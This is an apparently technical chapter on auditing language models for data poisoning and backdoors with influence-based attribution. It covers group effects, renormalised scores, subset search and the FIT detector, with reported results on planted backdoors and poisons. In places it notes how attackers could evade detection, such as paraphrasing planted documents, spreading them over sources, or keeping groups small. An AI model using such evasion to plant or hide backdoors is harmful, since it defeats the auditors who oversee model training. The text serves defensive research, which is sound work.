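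Even perfect leave-one-out estimates can fail to identify the documents behind a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents install a backdoor, it will almost certainly still work with 249, so the true effect of removing any one of them is close to zero. The auditor therefore needs to know the effect of removing the whole group.

### Why a good average is not enough

An auditor might read the first hundred or thousand documents in a ranking of billions. The LDS hardly depends on those documents, because each prediction is a sum over a large share of the training data.

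When poisoned documents are rare, a method could rank them at random and still get a good linear datamodeling score (LDS). Suppose a training set has 250 poisoned documents and, as in Dagli and colleagues' test, each model is retrained on a subset containing 30% of the data. A typical subset would have about 75 poisoned documents, and nearly all would have between 54 and 96. In the pretraining study by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to install a backdoor reliably, so the backdoor might fail in all 256 retrained models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, every subset would have about 750, and the backdoor might work in every model. In both cases, the models would differ for reasons that have little to do with the poison, so the LDS would depend little on how the method ranked the poisoned documents.

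Some of Dagli and colleagues' other experiments also show that the LDS is a poor guide to the top of a ranking. They used several methods to choose the 1,000 best examples out of 100,000 for each of 66 tasks, and fine-tuned a new model on each selection. TF-IDF had almost no ability to predict the results of retraining on random subsets of this dataset, with an LDS of 0.025 compared with 0.211 for AirRep. Yet the models trained on its selections scored 49.5 on average, compared with 49.7 for AirRep and 43.0 for random selection.

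A method with a high LDS can also fail to rank the most helpful documents first. STRIDE had the best LDS in pretraining, so training the model again on its highest-ranked documents should make the query more probable. Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the top 10, 20 or 50 documents and compared the change in log-probability per token with the change from random documents. The differences were tiny, between −0.0125 and +0.0055. Ten of the twelve were negative. The paper presents this as a success, but by its own formula a negative value means that the random documents helped more.

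Their test with leaked benchmark problems is closer to an audit. They put 100 copies of each leaked problem into the fine-tuning data, which raised the model's accuracy on those problems from about 13% to between 82% and 90%. For one of these models, they used LoGra to look for the training copies of 45 leaked problems. The copy ranked near the very top for 15 problems and near the very bottom for 12, as if training on those 12 had made the model worse at them. The other 18 had scores close to zero. An auditor who read only the top of the list would have found a third of the copies, and one who also read the bottom would have found 60%.

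## Why groups of similar documents are hard to see

When many documents teach the same thing, removing one has little effect, but removing them all can have a large effect. The group effect is the change in an output when someone removes a whole set of documents and retrains the model. It can be far larger than the sum of the leave-one-out effects, which are the changes from removing each document alone. Influence scores can't reflect this difference because the formula is linear in the document's gradient, so the score of a set is always the sum of its members' scores.

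### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and shows some behaviour with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. There are 1,000 training documents. Of these, $k$ are identical and teach the behaviour, each with the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$. The rest don't affect $w$, and a small penalty holds it down. Apart from a constant, training minimises

$$R(w) = \frac{k}{1000}\log(1+e^{-w}) + 0.0005\,w^2.$$

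Setting the derivative to zero gives $k\,\sigma(-w) = w$. The solution is $w = 1.63$ for 10 documents and $w = 4.10$ for 250. If we remove the whole group, only the penalty is left and $w$ returns to 0, so the group effects are 1.63 and 4.10.

For the influence estimates we need each document's gradient, which has size $\sigma(-w)$, and the curvature,

$$H = \frac{k}{1000}\,\sigma(w)\,\sigma(-w) + 0.001.$$

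The predicted fall in $w$ from removing one document is $\sigma(-w)/(1000H)$:

| Identical documents | Trained $w$ | Estimate for removing one | True effect of removing one | Sum of the estimates | True effect of removing all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| 250 | 4.10 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.81 | 4.10 |

For the two larger groups, the estimates for single documents are almost exactly right, but their sum is too small by a factor of more than two for 10 documents and a factor of five for 250.

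The shortfall has two causes. As the group pushes $w$ up, the model becomes confident and each document's gradient shrinks, from 0.5 at $w = 0$ to 0.016 at $w = 4.10$. The group also supplies much of the curvature that appears to hold $w$ in place, and this curvature disappears when the documents are removed. The 250 documents supply 80% of it, and the group of 10 supplies 58% despite being only 1% of the training data.

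This is a problem for an auditor who ranks documents one at a time. A document that is the only one teaching something scores about 100 times as high as each of the 250, so a harmless but unusual document could easily rank above all of them. Removing part of the group doesn't reveal much either. Removing 125 of the 250 documents lowers $w$ only from 4.10 to 3.54. Removing 240 lowers it to 1.63, and the model still shows the behaviour 84% of the time, compared with 98% when all 250 are present.

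Summed scores can still be useful for comparing groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained simple linear classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, most of them chosen to contain similar examples. They then retrained without each group in turn. The sums mostly understated the true effects, often badly, but put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

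They could not explain why the order was so accurate, and they constructed artificial datasets where it was not. The understatement is worst when few of the remaining documents constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. This seems to describe a backdoor with a rare trigger, since hardly any clean documents contain the trigger. In the worked example, a group of unrelated documents with a true combined effect of 0.9 would rank above the 250 documents, whose combined effect is 4.10.

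### The low-loss penalty

In real networks, the shrinking gradient also causes gradient-based scores to rank documents as uninfluential when the model already predicts them well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. By the chain rule, a document's gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the model's output and how the output changes with the parameters. The first factor is close to zero when the model is confident and right. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for common losses with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor.

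They demonstrated the problem with a task meant to be unrealistically easy. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and added 150 handwritten zeros, all labelled "airplane", from MNIST, a collection of digits. Networks trained only on the photographs classified zeros almost at random, choosing the wrong class 47.5% of the time. Networks also trained on the 150 zeros always classified new zeros as airplanes. The planted images were therefore clearly responsible, and they look nothing like the photographs.

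Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks and used several attribution methods on each to rank the training images by their influence on the classification of a new image of a zero. None of the standard methods consistently ranked the planted zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked images of frogs there, although frogs belong to the other class. During training, the typical loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and the zeros' gradients were correspondingly small.

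The methods that follow the training run, TracIn and its checkpoint version TracInCP, did better than influence functions, though still poorly. They use some gradients from before the model had learned the zeros. In the worked example, the documents' gradients are also large at the start of training, and TracIn would credit the group with at least the full 4.10. TracInCP, which ignores when the model saw each image, was the best of the standard methods. TracIn does take this timing into account, and the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass through the data, so it gave far more credit to zeros that came up early in that pass than to those that came up late.

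### Scaling every gradient to the same length

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. In the notation used so far, renormalised influence is

$$\tilde{\mathcal I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert}.$$

Only the direction of the document's gradient now matters. The gradient of the measurement is the same for every document, so scaling it wouldn't change the ranking.

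They call the corresponding version of TracInCP gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. With $m$ checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ and step sizes $\eta_j$, it is

$$\text{GAS}_f(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta_j\,\frac{\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_j)}{\lVert\nabla f(\theta_j)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_j)\rVert},$$

up to a constant factor for the batch size. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Here it does matter that the measurement's gradient is scaled, because its length differs between checkpoints. It tends to be longest early in training and at checkpoints where the model's prediction disagrees with its final one. Without the scaling, those checkpoints could dominate the sum.

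Renormalisation improved every method in the experiment with the zeros, raising the AUPRC by up to 25 times. The five highest-ranked images were now consistently zeros, and GAS did best overall. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use GAS in FIT, a detection procedure that looks for outputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples.

Scaling the whole gradient can leave a similar imbalance between layers. In a small image network with a backdoor, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient. A similarity score would mostly compare those two layers and could miss a signal anywhere else. The layerwise version scales each layer separately. Writing $\nabla_\ell$ for the part of a gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$,

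$$\text{GAS-L}_f(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta_j\sum_{\ell}\frac{\nabla_\ell f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\ell L(z,\theta_j)}{\lVert\nabla_\ell f(\theta_j)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\ell L(z,\theta_j)\rVert}.$$

The same change works for renormalised influence functions.

Renormalisation also helped on data with no planted examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd took images that a network sometimes misclassified, removed the training images that each method ranked as most influential, and retrained 20 times. Whatever share of the data they removed, using a renormalised method to choose the images led to at least as many errors as using the original method. The layerwise versions generally did best.

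After renormalisation, the score no longer estimates the size of an effect. In the worked example, each of the 250 documents has a renormalised score of 0.20, about 60 times the true effect of removing it, and the 250 scores add up to 50 instead of 4.10. But renormalised scores rank documents much better. A document that is the only one to teach something scores only four times as high as each of the 250, instead of 100 times. A sensible auditor would use renormalised scores to decide which documents to look at, and retraining to find out how much they matter.

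Renormalisation also scales a gradient to unit length when it is tiny because the model has little to learn from the document. This gives the document full weight, so irrelevant documents can rank highly. Sindlinger and colleagues found very short fragments near the top of their rankings and attributed them to this scaling.

### When large gradients mislead

The opposite error is to overrate documents with large gradients. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) used standard influence functions to look for the documents behind leaked personal information. The functions kept returning documents that contained a few tokens with very large gradients. When Liu and Yang removed such documents and retrained, the parameters sometimes barely changed or did not change at all.

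In the worked example, the estimate for a single document was right and only the sum was wrong, but here the single-document estimate is itself wrong. Liu and Yang argue that any violation of the formula's assumptions produces an error that can grow in proportion to the gradient. They tested this on a simple digit classifier by removing each of 100 images in turn and retraining, and the error grew roughly linearly with the size of the image's gradient. A few documents with badly overestimated scores can push the right one down the list, even if its own score is accurate.

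Their correction, called HAIF, scales the gradient of each token before adding them up. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on token $t$, the score is

$$\text{HAIF}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)\cdot\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad u=\sum_t\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

It contains no Hessian. Renormalised influence scales only the whole document, so one surprising token can still determine the direction of the document's gradient. RelatIF, an earlier method, divides the influence score by $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert$, the size of the parameter shift that the document would cause. It also works on whole documents, and Liu and Yang found it unsatisfactory for tracing leaks.

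The main test of HAIF used biographies that a language model wrote about invented people. Models were trained on these biographies and then asked for details such as a phone number. A trace succeeded if the top-ranked document was that person's biography. HAIF improved accuracy by 21% to 74% over the best earlier influence function, depending on the model. In a harder version, where the biography never stated the answer, the improvement was 3% to 46%. For example, the text might say that someone was born on a certain festival, and the question asked for the date.

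These tests had exactly one right document per question, so they don't show how well HAIF finds groups. Scaling by token could plausibly help with planted code, where a few lines contain the flaw and an unrelated random string elsewhere in the file might have a far larger gradient. But it could also hurt, because every bracket and common keyword that the model predicts with near certainty would count as much as a token in the flawed lines.

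### Searching for the most influential subset

Ideally, an auditor would search for the set of $k$ documents whose removal would change the output most. Trying every set is impractical. There are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 documents out of 100, and checking them all would take about 200 days even at a microsecond each.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) use a shortcut: they calculate an influence score for every data point, then add up the $k$ highest scores to predict the effect of removing those $k$ points. They developed this method for economics, where a policy may rest on the results of one study. In a study of small loans in Mexico, they found that a single household out of about 16,500 determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower business profits.

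An auditor can check the chosen data points by rerunning the analysis once without them. If the result changes, then a set with at least that much effect exists, however rough the method that found it. (With a neural network, the auditor would have to average several runs.) If the result doesn't change, there may still be another set that the method missed.

Broderick and colleagues found that a result can depend on a few data points even when the model is correct, the dataset is large and there are no gross outliers. This happens when the effect is weak compared with the noise in the data. By analogy, a model's choice between a safe and an unsafe way of writing some unusual line of code might depend on a few benign files.

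Taking the top $k$ scores can fail because similar points hide each other's effects, which statisticians call masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) give a simple case in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and put a clump of 10 far off to one side. A straight line fitted to all the points has a slope of 0.52, but without the clump the slope is −0.99. Removing one point of the clump leaves the line where it was, because the other nine hold it there. The method of Broderick and colleagues chose a mixture of clump and ordinary points to remove, and the line still sloped upwards without them. A version that used the exact effect of removing each point also failed to reverse the slope.

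A natural improvement is a greedy search, which removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates all the scores, and repeats. As the clump shrinks, its remaining points gain influence. The search found all 10 points, and Huang and colleagues could not construct a realistic dataset on which the exact version of the method failed. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that greedy search also beat a single ranking on average for a small neural network.

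Greedy search can't take back a bad first choice, however. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, explain why this matters, using a formula for the slope of a fitted line. Removing a set $S$ lowers the slope by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} c_i},$$

where $w_i$ measures how strongly point $i$ pulls the slope up and $c_i$ is the curvature it supplies. A set can have a large effect because its points pull hard, or because little curvature remains once they are gone.

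Suppose there are three points of type A, with $w=3$ and $c=0.1$, and three of type B, with $w=2$ and $c=3$. All the other points pull the slope down and supply 0.7 of curvature between them, so the total is 10. Removing one A lowers the slope by $3/9.9=0.30$, and removing one B lowers it by $2/7=0.29$. Here is what happens when we look for the best three points to remove:

| Method | Points removed | Fall in the slope |
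| --- | --- | --- |
| Three highest single effects | A, A, A | 0.93 |
| Greedy search with refitting | A, B, B | 1.79 |
| Best possible set | B, B, B | 6.00 |

Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the best set without trying them all. It picks the $k$ points with the highest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$, sets $\eta$ to the fall in the slope that removing this set would cause, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the example, it starts with $\eta=0$ and picks the three As. With $\eta=0.93$, each B scores 4.8 and each A 3.1, so it switches to the Bs, and the set doesn't change again. The term $\eta c_i$ accounts for the curvature lost when a point is removed, which influence scores leave out.

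These methods are hard to apply to a language model. The exact algorithm handles one coefficient of a linear model at a time, and a strict greedy search for 250 documents would need 250 training runs.

### Correcting the estimate for a whole group

If the auditor already has a candidate group, it is possible to estimate its effect better than by adding up scores. Koh and colleagues tested a Newton step, which takes the group's curvature out of the Hessian before inverting it:

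$$\Delta\theta \approx \left(H-\frac1n\sum_{z\in S}\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\right)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For identical documents that supply a share $c$ of the curvature in the direction that matters, the Newton step divides the summed estimate by $1-c$. In the worked example, it gives exactly 1.63 and 4.10, because only a quadratic penalty remains after the removal, and a Newton step has no error on a quadratic. On real data, Koh and colleagues found it very accurate in most cases. However, it needs a new inverse for every candidate group, whereas the influence formula uses the same one throughout.

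*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) avoids this with a series expansion. The factor $1/(1-c)$ equals $1+c+c^2+\dots$, and adding up influence scores keeps only the 1. A second-order correction also keeps the next term, which depends on pairs of documents in the group and so can reflect their similarity. The correction requires only one more multiplication by the Hessian. In the worked example, stopping at $1+c$ raises the estimates from 0.69 to 1.09 and from 0.81 to 1.47. The correction helps least when the group supplies nearly all the curvature, because the series then converges slowly, and this is the case where the auditor most needs it.

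In experiments with linear classifiers, the correction made little difference for small random groups. It helped consistently for groups of images from the same class, even fairly small ones, raising the correlation with retraining by at least 15%. In a small neural network with two hidden layers, the estimates underestimated the effects of groups both with and without the correction, and neither version correlated significantly with retraining. Basu and colleagues also used the pairwise terms to search for the most influential group. This search found groups with more estimated influence than selecting the examples with the highest individual scores did, but only on synthetic data and for groups of 10% to 30% of the training set.

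### Forming the groups

Auditors can't test every possible group, so they have to decide which documents belong together before they can estimate a group's effect. They can then score the group as a unit. Its gradient is the sum of its members' gradients, which ordinary training software computes for a batch. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) scores groups this way to save computation, and in small and medium-sized experiments it reports accuracy similar to that of scoring single points.

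Near-duplicates are the easiest documents to group, because a program can find them by looking for long shared strings of words. Grouping them handles the purest case of masking, in which copies of one document hide each other. This method won't catch an attacker who has a language model rewrite the same lesson 250 times.

Documents can also be grouped by source, such as a website, code repository or contractor, regardless of their wording. If a source turns out to be responsible, the auditor also knows where to investigate. Koh and colleagues grouped 392,702 sentence pairs by the paid worker who wrote them. The summed influence of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of retraining without those examples. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence, so counting documents can't replace scoring them. The auditor has to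 choose between total and average influence. A large website can reach a high total just because it has many pages, while an average would dilute the influence of a few planted pages. An attacker can also make grouping by source less effective by spreading the documents over many sources.

An auditor can also group documents by the similarity of their gradients, and may have computed those gradients already. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes computing a gradient for each example, projecting it to fewer dimensions, and running a standard clustering algorithm on the results. *GradientSpace* (2025) applied a similar method to a mixture of finance, creative writing, mathematics and code, and the method grouped examples from different fields when they pushed the model the same way. This is promising for an auditor because planted documents might cover unrelated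 subjects and still teach the same thing.

However, such clusters are usually far too coarse. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) divided about 80,000 coding examples into four clusters, and a manual check of 400 examples found that 82% matched the main type of task in their cluster, such as algorithms or mathematical reasoning. The average cluster held 20,000 examples, so 250 planted ones would make up about 1% of it and would probably be grouped with other programs of the same type. Clustering only the documents with high renormalised scores may work better, because these all push the model towards the suspect output.

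Finally, auditors can group documents by what the model represents while reading them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. Auditors can then add up influence by feature to get groups with readable labels, such as "tax relief". Kowal and colleagues did this for a model with harmful opinions. When they used ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms and tax, which had merely appeared in the query.

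## Scoring an output for an abnormal concentration of influence

Auditors can use influence scores to choose which documents to read, and the pattern of scores for an output may also show whether that output is suspicious. If an attacker changed an output with only a few documents, each of them must be unusually influential on it. The scores should then include a small group far above the rest, which statisticians call a heavy upper tail. An output that the model learned in the ordinary way should have many weak influences and few strong ones.

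Hammoudeh and Lowd based their detection procedure, FIT, on this reasoning. The auditor supplies a list of outputs, and FIT ranks them by how heavy the upper tail of each output's influence distribution is. It scores the model's own predictions, so the auditor doesn't need the right answers or a set of clean examples. However, the list must contain at least one affected output. For a backdoor, that means the model's response to an input that contains the trigger, and the auditor may not know the trigger.

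### How FIT works

For each output on the list, FIT computes an influence score for every training item. Hammoudeh and Lowd use GAS, their renormalised score, to avoid the low-loss penalty. Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the scores for one output. Their centre and spread differ from output to output, so FIT converts them to a common scale:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{v_i-\text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $Q$ measures the spread of the scores. It is roughly the 25th percentile of the absolute differences between all pairs of scores, multiplied by 2.22. This factor makes $Q$ equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

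With the more familiar mean and standard deviation, planted items could make one another look less extreme. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 100 all equal 10. The high scores raise the overall mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.1, so each is only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The median and $Q$ change much less, so each high score is about 8 on FIT's scale.

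FIT then takes the $\kappa$-th largest value of $\sigma_i$ as the output's tail score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 training documents and $\kappa=10$:

| | Median | $Q$ | Tenth-largest influence score | Tail score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary output | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 2.3 |
| Suspect output | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 8.0 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the tenth-largest of 1,000 should be about 2.3 spreads above the median, because it marks off the top 1%. For the suspect output, at least ten documents score eight or more spreads above the median, which would almost never happen by chance with bell-shaped scores.

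With $\kappa=1$, a single odd document could make an output look suspicious. With $\kappa=10$, up to nine odd documents hardly affect the tail score, but a planted group of fewer than ten also goes unnoticed.

FIT has no fixed threshold, because the normal tail score depends on the model, the data and the training settings. It only compares outputs with each other. For models that sort inputs into several classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that FIT generally works better if the median and $Q$ come only from training items with the same label as the output. It also helps to rank each output only against others with that label. (A later score, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), measures whether any example in a trusted set can explain the output.)

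### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on four published attacks. In the speech and image backdoors, a trigger made a network misclassify spoken digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, respectively. The other two attacks had no trigger. The image poison was meant to change the classification of one photograph, and the text poison that of one short film review. For the text attack, they used RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

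FIT had to rank the affected outputs above the others. These are the AUPRC values, averaged over the versions of each attack. GAS-L is the variant of GAS that scales each layer separately, and the simpler methods use the model's confidence or the distance to similar training items:

| Attack | Planted / clean training items | Affected / other outputs | FIT with GAS | FIT with GAS-L | Best simpler method |
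| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 / 3,000 | 10 / 220 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Image backdoor | 150 / 9,850 | 35 / 250 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Text poison | 50 / 67,349 | 1 / 125 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Image poison | 50 / 24,950 | 1 / 450 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

When only one output is affected, the AUPRC is 1 divided by that output's rank. An average of 0.83 could mean that the affected photograph ranked first in two-thirds of the trials and second in the rest.

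The text result is the most encouraging for language models, since only 0.07% of the training reviews were planted. GAS also ranked the planted reviews themselves almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.998, compared with 0.20 for TracInCP and 0.004 for standard influence functions.

These results depend on some choices that a real auditor would have to make without knowing the attack. GAS-L did about as well as GAS on three attacks but much worse on the image poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd set $\kappa$ to 2 for that attack and to 10 for the others. On text, any $\kappa$ from 1 to 25 gave nearly the same result. In another test of the image poison, raising $\kappa$ from 2 to 10 barely affected GAS but cut the AUPRC of GAS-L from 0.40 to 0.19.

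GAS also relies on checkpoints from throughout training. With only the final checkpoint, its AUPRC for ranking the planted items fell from nearly 1 to 0.95 on four of the film reviews, and from 0.91 to 0.71 on three versions of the image poison.

Even at this scale, scoring all the training data for one review took about 2.5 hours on a Tesla K80, an old Nvidia chip, so 126 reviews would have taken 13 days. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore made a first pass with very few checkpoints and ran the full calculation only for the reviews with the heaviest tails. They saw no meaningful loss of accuracy.

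### Removing the items behind a flagged output

Once an auditor has a suspect output, the same scale can guide the removal of training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove every item whose $\sigma_i$ exceeds a cutoff, retrain the model and check the output. If it hasn't changed, they compute the scores again and repeat, lowering the cutoff as they go. The first number in each pair is for GAS and the second for GAS-L:

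| Attack | Planted items removed | Clean items removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% / 98.1% | 0.07% / 0.17% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% / 92.3% | 0.50% / 0.73% | 90.5% | 0% | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| Text poison | 99.6% / 99.9% | 0.02% / 0.03% | 97.9% | 0% | +0.2 / +0.1 |
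| Image poison | 65.1% / 58.6% | 0.02% / 0.03% | 77.9% | 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The zeros are guaranteed, because the procedure stops only when the chosen output changes. The small loss of clean data, about 13 of 67,349 reviews (0.02%) in the text test, is more informative, as are the results on inputs that carried the trigger but played no part in the removal. On these inputs, the speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

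In the image poison test, more than a third of the planted images stayed in the data. Removing the rest was enough to correct the model's output for the one photograph, but an auditor who wants to find every planted item would need to keep looking.

Each of these tests began with an output the researchers knew was affected. In practice, FIT might flag a correct output, and the procedure would then remove data until the model got it wrong. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this with correctly classified images, the procedure removed 28% to 51% of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 6 to 21 percentage points. They recommend having a person check the flagged output first, or limiting how much data the procedure can remove.

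### Ordinary language-model outputs also have heavy tails

In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, the scores of clean items roughly followed a bell curve, which made a planted group easy to see. Scores in large language models are distributed differently. Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million pretraining passages and fitted several distributions to the 500 highest scores for each query. A power law fitted best for most queries.

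In a power law, doubling the score threshold always divides the number of passages above it by the same factor. For three of the queries, the fitted distribution has a tail so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite, which implies that this factor is at most 4. On a bell curve, moving the threshold from three to six standard deviations above the mean divides the number of passages above it by more than a million.

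A heavy tail alone is not evidence of poisoning, because ordinary outputs also have one. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The queries used ordinary outputs, such as the statement that economists measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index.

Still, no single passage dominated. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would make the completion about 2.7 times as probable. In their largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage that scored above 1. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, says that the influence follows a power law but is still diffuse.

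By that standard, a single document with a score of 3 would be very unusual. But suppose 250 planted documents together raised a completion's log-probability by 5, making it about 150 times as probable. Each would contribute only 0.02 on average, which is not unusual.

A power law also changes which value of $\kappa$ works. Suppose an auditor scores 5 million passages for an ordinary output. The top 500 follow a power law in which doubling the score divides the number of passages by 2.8, and the rest follow a bell curve. A poisoned output has the same scores plus 250 planted documents, each with $\sigma_i=30$. These are the tail scores:

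| $\kappa$ | Ordinary output | Poisoned output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 11 | 30 |
| 250 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

With $\kappa=10$, the poisoned output looks exactly like the ordinary one, since more than ten harmless passages already score above 30. Both tail scores are also far above the 8 that seemed suspicious in the example with 1,000 documents. The planted group is obvious with $\kappa$ at 100 or 250, but no longer stands out at 1,000. An auditor who doesn't know the size of the group could try several values, but this raises the chance of a false alarm.

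Different kinds of output also have different tails. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) again found power laws in two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining passages for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer.

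On this scale, individual documents usually mattered more for facts than for mathematics, and the amount varied more from one fact to the next. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for the mathematical questions. Factual answers therefore look more suspicious if the auditor measures the size of the top scores, and mathematical answers if the auditor measures their share. (Dividing by information content would make no difference to FIT, because dividing by $Q$ already cancels any constant factor.)

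High concentration can also be noise. In Ruis and colleagues' larger model, the top document for the mathematical question with the steepest power law had nothing to do with the question. Grosse and colleagues often saw irrelevant passages near the top when nearly all of a passage's influence came from a few tokens. They marked a passage as spurious if

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1}>\frac23,$$

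where $a$ lists the influence of each token. Two equally influential tokens give 0.71 and three give 0.58, so the rule catches passages in which one or two tokens carry almost everything. They couldn't tell whether such passages reflect an error in the method or a real influence. An auditor should be careful about discarding them, because a planted document may also owe its influence to a short trigger or one line of code.

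### Harmless reasons for a heavy tail

An output that states a fact found in only 20 documents out of billions could easily have a heavy tail of influence, even if nobody planted the fact. Ruis and colleagues' larger model correctly gave the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened, which probably few documents mention. For 55% of the factual questions put to their smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer.

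Research on memorisation suggests that such cases are common. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the theory that networks need to memorise rare examples to do well on other inputs of the same rare kind. In two of its three image collections, a significant fraction of the training examples had high memorisation scores. Some high-scoring images were unusual but valid examples, and others were outliers or mislabelled.

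One harmless example can have a very large effect. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models on random subsets of 40,000 examples and measured how much including a rare example reduced the loss on it. The average reduction was 2.41 and the largest was 80, far above the typical training loss. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), mislabelled examples and useful examples of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable during training. An auditor therefore can't separate planted documents from valuable rare ones by their scores alone and has to look at their contents.

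One rare example can't raise the tail score much when $\kappa$ is 10, but widely copied text can. A software licence, a famous speech or a popular snippet of insecure code may appear in thousands of documents. If a model recites such a text, the copies will probably all score highly for that output. Renormalisation strengthens this effect by giving memorised text full weight. Counting near-duplicates once would avoid this false alarm but would also hide an attacker's copies.

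### Comparing a suspect with matched outputs

An auditor can allow for harmless causes by comparing the suspect output with others that share them. In CrowdStrike's Tibet case, the auditor could give the model the same coding tasks with the names of other regions that training data rarely mentions. If the influence scores for vulnerable code from those tasks have equally heavy tails, rarity is enough to explain the tail for Tibet.

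The comparison can also be built into the score, as when Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a matched correct one. If a group of documents taught the model the difference between the two, the result should be well above zero for that group and not consistently positive or negative for the rest of the data. The same check would work for a suspected cluster, with vulnerable and safe code in place of the two sentences.

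*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes matched controls in the training data. In one test, 1,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples had a trigger, and half of those were harmful and half harmless. A method that only detected the trigger would rank both groups equally high, so comparing their rankings tests whether a method has found the cause of the harm.

Suppose an auditor has computed tail scores for $m$ matched outputs, and $b$ of them are at least as high as the suspect's. If nothing distinguishes the suspect from the matched outputs, the probability of it ranking so high is at most

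$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

With 99 matched outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. This might be convincing for one output that was already under suspicion. But an auditor who examines 1,000 outputs and flags each one with $p\le 0.01$ will flag about ten harmless outputs by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 1,000 outputs, each output needs $p\le 0.00005$, which takes at least 19,999 matched outputs. Reusing stored gradients makes this more practical. At the speed Li and colleagues measured for LoRIF, one H200 would take about 900 hours to score ten billion documents for 20,000 outputs. Finding 20,000 comparable outputs is probably harder than scoring them.

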